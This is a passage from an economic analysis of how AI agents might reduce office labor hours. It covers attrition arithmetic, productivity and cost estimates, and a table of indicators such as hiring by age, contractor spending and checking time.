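The forecast also depends on how long the change takes. If the accounts office's business grows by 5% a year and agents reach the 40% level in two years, the office will need 23% fewer hours. If the same change takes seven years, hours will be almost level. If 10% of the staff leave each year and the office hires nobody, it will lose 19% of its staff over the two years and have to lay off about 4% of the original staff. A warehouse where 40% of workers leave each year could make the same cut and still be hiring. If agents spread as fast as their developers expect, the job-retention claim could fail in offices even though it has mostly held in logistics.

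Current data suggest a much slower pace. A 30% fall in labor per unit equals a 43% rise in output per hour. Baslandze and colleagues estimate from executives' answers that AI raised revenue per worker by about 0.6% in 2025 and would raise it by 1.9% in 2026. At 1.9% a year, a 43% rise would take 19 years. But their estimate averages over all kinds of work and includes companies that had not yet invested in AI, so a single office could move much faster. Executives also reported larger gains in output per worker than their revenue implied, perhaps because staff were still learning or spent the time they saved on other things. In Denmark, 85% of chatbot users said they spent the time they saved on other tasks.

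Whether agents create enough demand to make up for the lost hours depends partly on what they cost. Suppose wages are 70% of the cost of an office service, and agents cost a tenth of the wages they save. A 30% cut in labor per unit then lowers the cost of the service by 19%, and each 1% off the price would have to bring in about 2.3% more business to keep hours level. In the warehouse example, each 1% off the price had to bring in 3.3% more business, even though the cut in labor was smaller. Agents therefore have a better chance than robots of creating enough demand to keep hours level, provided that customers get the saving and want more of the service.

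Agents aren't always that cheap, however. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, which would be about $600,000 over a working year, and Udinmwen reports that the heaviest users reached $23,000 a day. OpenAI's own cost is lower, and few employers would pay so much. But if agents cost half the wages they save, the same office service would need 4.1% more business for each 1% cut in its price.

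### Indicators to track

Forecasters can watch several measures that would have given early warning in logistics. Total employment is the least useful because it stays steady while hiring, contracting and the tasks workers do change.

| Indicator | Sign that agents are replacing workers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring and departures by age and exposure | Hiring falls in exposed jobs while departures don't rise | Education and the pandemic also affect the gap |
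| Hours and output at firms that use agents, and at their rivals | Hours fall at users, or rivals lose more than users gain | Few countries record which firms use agents |
| Spending on freelancers, contractors and AI | Payments to people fall as payments for AI rise | Leaves out the staff who check the AI |
| Tasks that agents finish, and the time people spend checking | Completion rises and checking time falls | Developers choose the tasks and rarely publish checking time |
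| Prices of the services that agents help produce | Prices stay level while labor per unit falls | Quality may improve at the same time |
| Job postings for exposed work, such as dispatching | Postings fall faster than for other jobs | Postings can rise without hiring |
| Training time and pay in the remaining jobs | People learn the job faster, and pay lags behind | Salary records often leave out bonuses |

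Some of these data are already public. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard* tracks employment by age and AI exposure at companies that use ADP, and the lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) says that new figures appear every month. If the shortfall for young workers keeps growing in occupations where people hand tasks to AI, and also appears in national surveys, the case that AI is responsible will be much stronger. If the shortfall stops growing as agents improve, the pandemic and changes in education will look like better explanations.

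Data on how many hours agents save and how many hours people spend checking the agents' work would improve the forecast most, but they are the hardest to get because only employers have them. Equitable Growth recommends standard rules for reporting job losses and gains from AI. Such rules would be more useful if companies also had to report hours of work, unfilled vacancies and payments to contractors, because a company could automate a great deal of work without laying anyone off.
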